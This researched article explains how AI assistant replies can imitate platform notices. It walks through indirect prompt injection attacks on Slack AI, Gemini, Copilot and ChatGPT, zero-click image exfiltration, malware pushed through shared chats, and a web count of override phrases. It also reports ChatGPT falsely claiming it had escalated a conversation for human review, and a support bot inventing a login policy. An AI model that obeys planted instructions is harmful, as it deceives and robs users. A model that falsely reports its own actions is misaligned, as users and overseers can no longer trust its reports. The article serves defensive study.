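# AI model output that imitates system notices and platform interfaces

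## What the model writes and what the platform draws

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot show their answers in the same window as messages from the company running the service, including sign-in prompts, account warnings and notices about usage limits. A language model, a program that produces text in response to text, writes the answers, while the company's own code produces the messages. Because both appear on one screen, often in the same typeface, users can mistake an answer for a message from the company. A false notice is model output that looks or reads like a message from the platform.

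Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise a long web page they have open. The reply gives a fair summary, then ends with a warning in bold that an unfamiliar device has signed in to the user's account, and a link for securing the account. The platform detected no such sign-in. The model added the warning because hidden text on the page instructed it to.

### From characters to a live link

For an ordinary chat reply, the model produces only a string of characters. Most assistants write that string in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks mark bold type and a link is written as a phrase in square brackets followed by a web address in parentheses. An image is written the same way, with an exclamation mark in front. At this stage the warning has no underline and nothing to click, and storing it in a log file would do no harm.

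Software called the renderer then turns the model's text into formatted text, links, images and buttons, usually by converting Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages. For a link, the renderer displays the phrase as clickable text and hides the address. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, could write such links and so hide a suspicious address behind innocent wording.

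The browser then displays the HTML. In the model's text, an image differs from a link only by an exclamation mark, but the browser handles the two differently. It contacts a link's server only when the user clicks. To draw an image, it has to request the file, so it contacts the server named in the image's address as soon as the reply appears. Whoever runs that server receives the full address, including anything the model wrote into it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by a US non-profit, lists this as a way to steal private data without a click from the user.

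Markdown has no notation for a button. A product can show a generated interface (buttons, forms, diagrams or whole pages that the model produces) in two ways. It can run code that the model wrote, or it can let the model fill in a structured description, such as a label and an action, and match that description to a ready-made component.

Every working element in a reply therefore depends on code that the product's developers chose to write or adopt. If a renderer printed the model's characters unchanged, the reply would show stray asterisks, and no link or image would work. The user could still read the warning and copy the address by hand, because the renderer has little control over the reply's wording.

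*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of risks from the security non-profit OWASP, includes the case of a model producing JavaScript or Markdown that the browser interprets as code when the platform renders it carelessly. The result is cross-site scripting, in which an outsider's program runs inside the page with the page's own permissions. Such a program could redraw the menus and sign-in prompts as well as the reply.

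### Two regions of one screen

Platform controls are the parts of the screen that the product's code draws, such as menus, sign-in prompts and account warnings. Security writers call them "chrome". The reply area is where the model's output appears.

Browser makers have long dealt with a similar boundary between the browser's toolbar and the web page beneath it, which they call the line of death. Eric Lawrence, who has worked on Microsoft's browsers, describes its weaknesses in text/plain's *The Line of Death* (2017). A site controls the pixels below the toolbar, so it can draw anything there, including a second browser window with its own toolbar. By Lawrence's account, a large financial company once passed a screenshot of such a fake around its whole information security department, and nobody recognized it as fake. Lawrence spotted it because the two window frames came from different versions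 of Windows.

An AI assistant on the web lies entirely below that line. The browser handles the account menu and the model's reply as content from one site, and nothing in the address bar separates them, so the product has to draw a second line inside its own page. Lawrence writes that web applications often get this wrong and gives the example of Outlook.com, which placed its "trusted sender" notice in the same area as the body of the email. Phishers put their own copy of the notice at the top of their messages. *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, a paper on the same weakness in browser security signals, uses the term "trusted path" for what such designs lack, a channel from the software to its human user that outside content cannot counterfeit.

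A reply in this position starts out more credible than a phishing email because the user chose to visit the site and asked for the text. The usual advice to check the address bar gives false reassurance, since this really is the assistant's site. In the running example, the summary above the warning is accurate too. Greshake and colleagues expected that users might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email, because nobody yet had experience of attacks delivered this way, but they did not test this on users.

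Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome, reports the project's research finding that users understand the line of death poorly, and that position on the screen matters less than familiarity and cues such as logos or account names. Users may therefore not discount a model-written warning just because it appears in the reply area. An assistant with access to a user's mail or saved preferences may also have the account name, which the model can include in the warning.

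A Markdown reply can use headings, bold type, emoji and links, but it cannot copy a dialog box pixel by pixel as a web page can, unless the product also accepts images or generated pages. A copy also cannot do what the original does. The Chromium project points out that a fake permission prompt grants no permission. Likewise, a false account warning changes nothing in the account, and the harm comes when the user acts on it, such as by typing a password into the linked page.

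Chromium also holds that attackers usually gain less by faking warnings than by faking reassurance, though it acknowledges that tech-support scams use fake warnings. This doesn't make fake warnings in chat replies much less worrying, because the attacker in the running example wants the user to click, and a warning gives the user a reason to.

### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

The hidden text on the page worked by indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions it reads in a page, email or file, although the user never gave them. Earlier work had assumed that the person attacking a chatbot was the person typing into it. Greshake and colleagues, who gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, because both reach the model as ordinary language.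 An outsider who can write to the data can then steer the application remotely.

The researchers tried this on Bing Chat and on a mock chat application built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with simulated search, email and memory tools. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in the HTML comments of a local page, where no reader would see them, and the model followed them. Requests that Bing Chat's filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they were planted in the page. The model usually kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the session.

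The paper's fraud test comes closest to a false notice. The planted text told Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify an account. It left the persuasion to the model, which added a time limit without being told to. In another test, the model was instructed only to get the user to follow a link, and it described the link as an urgent security update for the browser. The paper also mentions the possibility of output "masquerading as an official request from the service provider" but does not demonstrate it.

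The researchers tested systems from early 2023. They played the victim themselves and reported examples but no success rates, so the paper shows that such replies can occur, but not how often they would or how many people would believe them. Companies have since added defences. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI lists several, including model training, monitoring and link checks, but still expects attackers to keep developing new methods.

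A database can receive a value through a separate channel, known as a parameterised query, so that it never runs the value as a command. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, reports that language models have no clean equivalent, according to OWASP's latest guidance. OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing, with the model in place of the person deceived. In the running example, the model treats text from the page as an instruction, and the user then mistakes the model's output for a system notice.

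### False notices without planted instructions

An outsider can also put text in front of users without getting the model to follow instructions. Some platforms let anyone publish a conversation, a customised assistant or a generated page on the platform's own domain. A visitor who follows a link to it sees a stranger's text under the platform's real address, which identifies the site but not the author.

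A fake notice can also appear inside an ordinary reply. MITRE's catalogue has an entry for content that adversaries write so that a system will retrieve it and a user will act on it. According to the entry, such content can be used on its own, without an injected instruction. For example, a document in a company's shared files might contain a fake notice from the IT department. Even if an assistant reads the document correctly and quotes it faithfully, the employee still sees the notice in the assistant's answer.

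The remaining source is the model's own error, which starts without an attacker. A model asked how to recover an account may invent a support address or a verification step and present it as if the company had written it. MITRE's *Publish Hallucinated Entities* describes adversaries who then set up a website or email address that a model has made up and wait for users. According to the ATLAS catalogue, different models have produced the same invented entities, so one registration may catch users of several assistants.

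Some defences depend on where the text came from. Software that searches incoming pages for planted instructions will find none in a published conversation or an invented support address. Display measures, such as limiting what becomes a live link or marking who wrote the text, apply regardless of its source.

### Deceiving the user and leaking data

A false notice does harm by deceiving the user. This is a one-click attack, because the user must follow the link or do something else the text asks for. A zero-click attack works when the reply is displayed, whether or not the user believes it, and usually relies on the image described earlier. *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, a running collection on the software developer Willison's weblog, describes the common form as tricking a chatbot into showing a Markdown image whose address carries private data to an outside server. The user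 may notice nothing, since the image can be tiny or blank.

A single link can also combine the harms. In a test conversation, Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat coax a name out of the user and then offer a link whose address contained information derived from that name. Clicking the link would have sent that information to the site's operator before the user read the page.

The two harms need separate fixes. Blocking images from outside servers would close the zero-click route but would not make the account warning less persuasive. Clearly labeling the warning as model-written might make the user doubt it, but would not affect a request the browser had already sent.

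### The MITRE and OWASP categories

Neither of the two catalogues that security teams consult most on this subject has an entry devoted to output that imitates the platform. The closest entry in MITRE's catalogue is LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, which covers prompts that alter parts of a reply to make it look trustworthy. It names links, recommended follow-up actions, the metadata of retrieved documents, and citations, which an attacker can forge. A security warning with a link clearly fits this entry. The silent image has its own entry, LLM Response Rendering.

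MITRE sorts attacks by the attacker's purpose. PromptRiskDB's copy of the *LLM Response Rendering* entry lists it under Exfiltration, as one would expect. insidejob's copy of the *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* entry lists it under Defense Evasion, which fits poorly because MITRE defines that category as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, and a false notice deceives a person. Both entries are rated "Demonstrated", meaning that researchers have shown the technique in controlled settings.

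OWASP classifies these problems by where the fault lies. Its 2025 text defines improper output handling as insufficient checking and cleaning of model output before it passes to other components, such as a browser. According to Respan's description of the new edition, published on August 3 (OWASP, 2026), improper output handling covers unsafe use of output, misinformation covers incorrect output, and checks on what goes into the model belong under prompt injection. The running example falls under all three. The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, the warning is misinformation, and a renderer that turns any address into a live link without a check is handling output improperly.

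In the new edition, improper output handling dropped from fifth place to tenth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the list, attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent, and notes that the entry was expanded to name renderers that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a reply. A community vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and a record of past incidents makes up the rest, so a low place is weak evidence that renderers seldom fail.

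OWASP's remedies in the 2025 text include encoding the model's output so that the browser treats it as text rather than code, and strictly limiting what the page may load. These measures address scripts and, if the limits cover images, silent requests. They have no effect on an ordinary sentence that falsely reports a sign-in, so the product also needs a way to show users that the model wrote it.

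## Published cases of false notices planted in replies

Between August 2024 and May 2026, researchers got the commercial assistants Slack AI, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT to show false notices. Each time, the user made an ordinary request and the assistant read text that an outsider or a colleague had planted. None of the published accounts gives a success rate or reports testing the notices on users who did not know about the attack.

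### An error message in Slack AI

Slack AI uses the messages in a company's Slack workspace to answer questions. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes a case in which a user asked Slack AI for an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another. The user had stored the key in a private channel. Slack AI replied that the message had failed to load and offered a link for signing in again. The link led to an outside site and its address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to whoever ran the site.

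The attacker could not see the private channel but had posted instructions in a public channel where they were the only member. Slack AI searched every public channel in the workspace, including those the user had never joined, so the model read the attacker's message alongside the user's and put the key into the link.

The notice was convincing partly because the user was waiting for a message to appear, and an expired login is a common reason for a failure. The citation also made it more convincing. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only the user's own private channel. A user who checked the source would have found their own message, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

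In PromptArmor's other demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a colleague's messages and got a similar link, but this one was ordinary phishing and contained no key. This time the citation did point to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, which makes them a poor way for users to trace the source of a suspicious sentence.

Slack at first found the evidence insufficient, then deployed a patch on August 20, 2024, the day PromptArmor published. Slack (2024) said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not describe the fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the search, the links or the citations. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* noted that the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. PromptArmor thought uploaded files, which Slack AI had just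 begun to read, might remove that requirement, but had not tested this.

### A phone number in Gemini's email summaries

With email, the attacker needs only the victim's address. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products. The user opened an email in Gmail and clicked the button for a Gemini summary. The summary ended with a warning that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password, and gave a phone number to call and a reference number to quote. Gemini had copied the warning from invisible text in the email.

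The warning about a Gmail password appeared inside Gmail, in a panel Google had built. The visible part of the email contained nothing suspicious. A user who called the number would reach a person who could ask for the password or talk them through "securing" the account.

This attack needed no link, image or attachment, so a renderer that blocked all outside images and disabled all links would still have shown the whole warning, including the phone number. The same renderer would have been much more effective against the Slack AI attack, which relied on a link to carry the key out of the workspace. The Slack user would have seen a puzzling error message with nothing to click.

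Figueroa advised email providers to remove invisible text before the model reads a message. The advice to companies using Gemini included scanning its summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Real emails from banks and airlines contain all of these, so the scan would also flag many harmless summaries. A phone number that appears in the summary but not in the visible email would be a better sign of a planted notice.

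Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes a journalist's own test, in which Gemini produced a similar password warning with a link in place of the phone number. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google trains its models to resist malicious instructions, removes suspicious links from summaries and asks the user to confirm certain actions. Only the training would affect a warning with a phone number, so these published defences suit the link version better. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google also declined to fix a related flaw involving hidden text, calling it social engineering.

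A Google spokesperson said that some further protections were still on the way and that the company had seen no evidence of criminals using the technique, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Gemini Email Summary Flaw Enables Hidden Phishing Attacks*. The lack of evidence is less reassuring when the false notice gives a phone number instead of a link, because a click leaves a record that a company can look for, while a phone call takes place outside Google's systems.

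### Copilot's answers in Outlook and Teams

Permiso, another security company, tried the same kind of attack on Microsoft Copilot in early 2026. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compared three places where a user can ask for an email summary: the Summarize button at the top of a message in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside it, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

When the planted instruction was crude and the email contained little else, Copilot detected it and refused to write a summary. Permiso then put the instruction in a longer, more natural email. The Summarize button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to answer, though it followed it in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's text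 at the end.

A developer who tested only the Summarize button, and only with the crude email, would have concluded that the defence worked. Permiso notes that users think of all three as simply Copilot. Someone who gets a refusal in one place may well try another.

In the full demonstration, a notice headed "Action Required" followed the summary. It reported a sign-in from an unrecognised device and offered a link styled as a button. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the flaw, told Underhill that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's window (*AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, 2026). This is Ahmeti's impression, not the result of a user test.

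Copilot could also search the user's other Microsoft data. In some tests, Permiso saw it fetch recent internal messages and put them in the link's address, much as Slack AI had done with the key. In one screenshot, Copilot wrote that it would look up the user's latest Teams messages with a named colleague, although the user had asked only for a summary of an email. Permiso cautioned that an attacker could not count on getting the data, because the result depended on the user's permissions and the company's security settings.

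Microsoft's response is the best documented of the four. The company reproduced the attack within five days of Permiso's report on January 23 and traced part of the problem to how certain email programs displayed content and handled links. It finished rolling out fixes on March 11 and published the flaw the next day under the vulnerability number CVE-2026-26133. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) lists the flaw with a severity of 7.1 out of 10. That rating is based on a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on data integrity, so it mostly measures the possible leak. A false warning that leaked nothing might have scored much lower, even if it had persuaded more people.

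### ChatGPT and the summarised web page

The running example closely resembles the attack in Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on May 29, 2026. The researchers opened a project page on the code-sharing site GitHub and used an option in the Firefox browser to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page accurately, then reported that someone had added a new device to the user's account. It gave the device's browser and city and included a link.

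Permiso got the same result with an ordinary web page on its own server, which ruled out GitHub as the cause. Permiso also does not consider the flaw a Firefox bug, since the browser only passed the page's text to ChatGPT. The victim would only have to visit a page and ask for a summary, so an attacker would not have to send them anything.

Three features of ChatGPT's display made the attack stronger. It made the planted link clickable, did not label the link as coming from the summarised page, and displayed images from outside servers, which let the researchers place a QR code in the reply. A user who scans the code opens the attacker's site on a phone, without whatever protection the desktop browser offers.

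Loading the images also gave an outside server the requester's IP address and browser type, along with the exact time. This zero-click leak was small, and Permiso did not show the contents of a conversation leaving ChatGPT. But the recorded details could confirm that a particular person had asked for a summary of a particular page, which might help an attacker choose whom to target next.

OpenAI marked Permiso's revised report as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso's timeline runs to the day of publication and mentions no fix.

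Ahmeti argued in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the renderer is a more reliable place for a defence than the model, because an attacker needs to get past the model's safeguards only once. Ahmeti wants links taken from a summarised page to look different from the assistant's own links, and images from such pages not to load automatically. Neither change would stop a plain-text warning like the one in the Gemini case. Ahmeti's broader proposal, that the software should track where content came from all the way to the display, matters more for such warnings.

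### What criminals have planted

Researchers carried out all four demonstrations. Criminals also plant instructions for AI systems, but in most published examples they are not trying to imitate a platform.

The nearest published cases come from email. *Threat Spotlight* (2025), by Barracuda, which sells email security, reported malicious instructions hidden in harmless-looking messages. In October 2026, Barracuda described a campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (summarised in Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment, an old way to get past security scanners. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden instructions could lead an assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had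 found, or whether any assistant had followed the instructions.

Barracuda also described an invoice email in which hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority action to its summary. The action was to change a supplier's payment details, which might lead an employee to send money to the attacker. Of the published examples found in circulation, this comes closest to the demonstrations because it uses the summary to deceive a person and asks for something specific. Still, the false item would look like a task from the company's own business rather than a message from the email service.

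*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports a similar find by Sublime Security, also an email security company, on October 22, 2026. The messages impersonated a cybersecurity company, demanded about $88,000 and went mainly to financial controllers. They contained invented earlier replies, an expiring discount and invisible instructions for assistants that summarise email or act on it. The fraud could work without an assistant, so a victim's payment would not show that the hidden instructions had any effect.

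An email can contain hidden text without being an attack on an assistant. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda had identified more than a million phishing attacks with large amounts of hidden text. That text was harmless filler, meant to get the emails past security filters. Counting every email with hidden text as an attack on an assistant would greatly overstate the problem.

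The clearest cases on the web targeted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as browsing and paying with little supervision. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, released by the security company Zscaler in mid-2026, describes two live campaigns. In one, a fake documentation site for programming software contained a hidden message to agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error.

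Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money, and ran it on the site with 26 language models. With four of them, the agent paid. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so it did not depend on agents. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small sum the site asked for. The campaign was real, but there is no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory ever paid.

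The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official address. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake, each in a different test, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. An assistant that accepted the fake might recommend it as the place to log in, which could harm a user who only reads the assistant's answer. Because the error would concern another company's website, the user could check it more easily than a false message from the assistant's own platform.

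### A count of the public web

Individual finds do not show how common planted instructions are. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) made one of the first large counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, most of them variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier orders.

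A matching phrase is weak evidence of an attack, because articles about these attacks quote the same words. The researchers grouped the matches and checked them, partly by hand, to separate real instructions from quotations and examples. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight in every million pages. Cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

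Most of the instructions were unrelated to fraud. In the Common Crawl portion, about 81% came from the sites' own operators. Across the whole collection, the largest group was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. The table gives the researchers' six categories. Some instructions fall into more than one, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Purpose of the instruction | Number found |
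|---|---:|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

The researchers have no category for instructions that deceive the person who reads the reply. Some of the 1,521 promotional instructions would do so indirectly, such as by making an assistant praise a product, but the user would not mistake the praise for a system notice. The closest match is a group of 1,262 nearly identical instructions to send the user to a different website. All of them came from 359 pages on a single host, so they reflect one operator's decision. None of the purposes or common wordings that the researchers list involves a false account warning.

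The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page supplied in four formats. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 1.1% when given its HTML. Small models complied most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. Closed commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT, complied in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. About a fifth of the HTML runs failed outright, mainly because the page was too long for the model, which explains part of the lower rate for HTML.

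The researchers suggest that plain text is riskier because converting a page to text keeps hidden passages but removes the markup that shows they were hidden. A developer who converts pages before a model reads them should therefore remove invisible passages first.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a well-made false notice would succeed. The conflict between an instruction to print random numbers and a request for a summary is easy for a model to detect, but adding an item to an otherwise accurate summary conflicts with the request far less. Permiso saw a similar difference in Copilot, which refused the crude instruction but sometimes followed one in a more natural email.

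The count also leaves out the places where three of the four demonstrations happened. Common Crawl collects public web pages, so it has no private email or company Slack messages. A site can also show its planted instructions only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The snapshot is more than a year old, and Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious instructions on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025.

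The search phrases also bias the results. The researchers found that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this. An instruction that asks only for an extra line at the end of the summary may contain none of those phrases. The researchers accept that they would have missed disguised wording, other languages and instructions inside images, and they call their figures a lower bound.

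The count also leaves out attacks that use no instructions. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a test in which an invented email conversation with nothing hidden in it misled an AI summarizer. The security company Forcepoint ran the test 60 times under six conditions and got false amounts and dates into summaries without giving the AI any commands, according to *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026).

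## False platform authority without planted instructions

False notices can appear without planted instructions, either on pages that outsiders publish on the platform's own site or through the model's errors. Criminals have used such pages to spread malware, and chatbots have made up a company policy and a report to the company's staff.

### Strangers' pages at an official address

Many assistants let users publish a conversation at the company's own web address, in a layout regular users recognize. Anthropic's Claude also lets users publish artifacts, the documents and small programs the model makes alongside a chat.

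The publisher is the user, so instead of tricking the model with hidden text, they can ask for the wording they want, try again until they get it, and share only the version that suits them.

*AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, a report by the security company Huntress, describes how a Mac user's computer was infected in December 2025. The user searched Google for ways to clear disk space and found, near the top of the results, a ChatGPT conversation and one with Grok, xAI's assistant, both on the companies' real sites. The user opened the ChatGPT page and pasted a command from it into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands. The command, which the page presented as a safe clean-up, installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

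Huntress found the pages in the results of several similar searches but did not say how many victims there were. The ChatGPT link stayed in Google's results for at least half a day after Huntress published its findings, according to Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware*.

That page relied on ChatGPT's reputation for useful advice. Another shared conversation, reported the same month, was made to look like official guidance from OpenAI. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) describes how Google ads aimed at people looking for OpenAI's Atlas browser led to an apparent installation guide on chatgpt.com.

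By February 2026, criminals were using Claude artifacts in the same way. Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) cites research by Moonlock Lab that found more than 15,600 exposed users across two versions of the campaign. Rescana's *Claude LLM Artifacts Exploited to Distribute Mac Infostealer Malware* reports over 15,000 views for a single artifact. Neither figure measures how many people ran the command.

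In May, people who searched for Claude's Mac app saw ads that showed the real claude.ai address. The ads led to shared chats made to look like official guides from Anthropic or Apple Support, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026).

The best measurements come from Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, which tracks six waves of ads, probably run by one operator. The operator first used fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service, then moved to shared Claude chats. The daily averages below are calculated from Trend Micro's totals.

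| Dates in 2026 | Where the ads led | Visits | Visits per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| April 8–13 | GitLab Pages | 753 | 126 |
| April 14–21 | GitLab Pages | 246 | 31 |
| April 22–28 | GitLab Pages | 652 | 93 |
| April 29–May 5 | GitLab Pages | 248 | 35 |
| May 6–14 | Almost all claude.ai | 294 | 33 |
| May 21–June 14 | claude.ai | 337 | 13 |

Trend Micro calls the visitors victims, although a visit does not mean that the visitor was infected. About a quarter of the 2,530 visits went to claude.ai, and daily traffic did not rise after the move. The move may still have helped the operator, because a page on claude.ai gives security filters no suspicious address to block and may persuade more visitors to run the command. Nobody has published a comparison of how many visitors to each site ran it.

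After Trend Micro reported the chats, Anthropic disabled them and banned the accounts responsible. It was adding further protections to the sharing feature, but Trend Micro does not describe those protections.

### A sign-in button in a custom agent

Some platforms let customers build custom agents, which are chatbots with their own instructions, tools and buttons. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrates an attack through Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building these agents. The researchers' agent had a page on a Microsoft address and resembled Microsoft's own Copilot. The main visible difference was a small icon for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio.

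The page displayed a sign-in prompt with a "Login" button. Microsoft's software supplied the button, but the agent's builder decided where it led. In the demonstration, it led to a request to give a malicious application access to the visitor's Microsoft account. If the visitor accepted, the agent received a token that gave access to the parts of the account covered by the request. The agent sent the token to the researchers from Microsoft's servers, so the theft did not appear in the visitor's own web traffic.

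The consent request here was real, and accepting it gave the application real access. Only the impression that Microsoft had built the agent was false. Chromium's reassurance that a fake permission prompt grants no permission therefore does not apply.

Microsoft had already changed its default rules in July 2025 so that ordinary users needed an administrator's approval to give applications access to files in SharePoint and OneDrive. A further change, announced for late October, would extend this restriction to email, chats and calendars, but not OneNote notebooks. Administrators who manage applications could still approve any of these permissions, which makes them the most valuable targets. Both changes limit what an attacker can open with a stolen token, but they don't restrict where an agent's builder can link the button.

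Datadog advises companies to set stricter consent rules and to watch for new agents and altered sign-in steps. But an attacker can build the agent in their own organisation, where the victim's company can't see it. The company might still notice an unusual consent in its own records, but only Microsoft could inspect the agent beforehand.

### Notices, separate domains and review

A platform that hosts users' pages can put a notice on each one stating that a user made it and that the company has not checked it. The notice should be in the platform controls, where the publisher can't edit it, and should stay in view as the visitor scrolls. The page could repeat the notice when a visitor copies a command, since they are then about to rely on the text. The notice should not include the publisher's chosen display name. If someone names their account "Apple Support", a line reading "Shared by Apple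 Support" would make the page look more like it came from Apple.

Hosting shared chats on a separate domain would also remove the official address. The ads that Malwarebytes described could display claude.ai because the shared chats were hosted there. If Anthropic had hosted them on an unrelated domain, the ads would have had to show that domain, and security filters could have treated it with more suspicion. A separate domain also helps isolate any code that a published page runs.

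A separate domain protects only people who know the company's real address and check for it. In the GitLab waves, GitLab kept its customers' pages on a separate domain, gitlab.io, but the operator put "claude" in the first part of the address and drew most of the campaign's traffic there.

Review can catch some pages before they spread. Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain terminal commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid ads. Checking for both matters because ordinary programming chats are full of commands, and blocking them all would make sharing useless to programmers. A chat that claims to come from a support department deserves review even without traffic from ads.

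For custom agents, the reviewer needs to check where each sign-in button leads and what access it requests. One check at publication is not enough if the builder can change the destination afterwards. The platform could require a new review after each change, or block agents without a verified publisher from requesting account access.

### A report that ChatGPT never filed

A false notice can also arise in a conversation with no outsider involved. Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, talked with ChatGPT for about three weeks. The conversation ran to more than a million words and convinced him he had discovered a powerful new formula. When he realised that the chatbot had been reinforcing his delusion, he tried to report it to OpenAI through the chat.

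*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for ..." and described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT claimed that the conversation had automatically set off an internal flag and that ChatGPT had also set one off manually, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

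Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole exchange. He wrote that ChatGPT could not start a human review and had no access to the system that flags conversations. Despite his four years at OpenAI, he found the replies so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

Like Gemini's phone-number warning, these replies contained nothing a renderer could block. A user who believes them has no reason to send another report. Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff, but Adler found that most of their answers, including advice on personalisation settings, were generic or irrelevant.

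OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. In its statement, OpenAI did not address the false claims of escalation.

Other users besides Brooks have received false statements of this general kind. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. All 19 had received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience. The researchers sought out people who reported harm, so the result cannot be extended to users in general. Conversations tended to continue longer after a message that misrepresented the chatbot's abilities, though the study could not establish which caused which.

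### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, customers of the programming tool Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. Some wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", who said this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was an AI program and that the company had no such policy. Angry customers cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a cofounder, publicly corrected the answer and apologised.

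Customers had good reason to trust the message because the invented policy explained real logouts and came from the company's own support service in answer to their question. As with Air Canada's chatbot, which had described a nonexistent refund policy, the false statement reached customers through an official channel.

Truell later said that the logouts seemed to come from a software fault affecting slow connections, which the company had fixed. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes him as saying that Cursor now clearly labels AI replies in email support. The label corrects the impression that Sam was a person, but customers cannot use it to check whether a policy is real. The program therefore also needs a current list of policies and an instruction to forward questions that the list does not answer.

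### Why models misdescribe the product around them

A model's information about the product comes only from its training and from the text that the product gives it. Training data contains many exchanges in which support staff escalate complaints, so a model is likely to promise escalation when a user complains. The model cannot check whether the product has any way to escalate a complaint unless the developers provide a description or a tool. The developers can also change the product after training.

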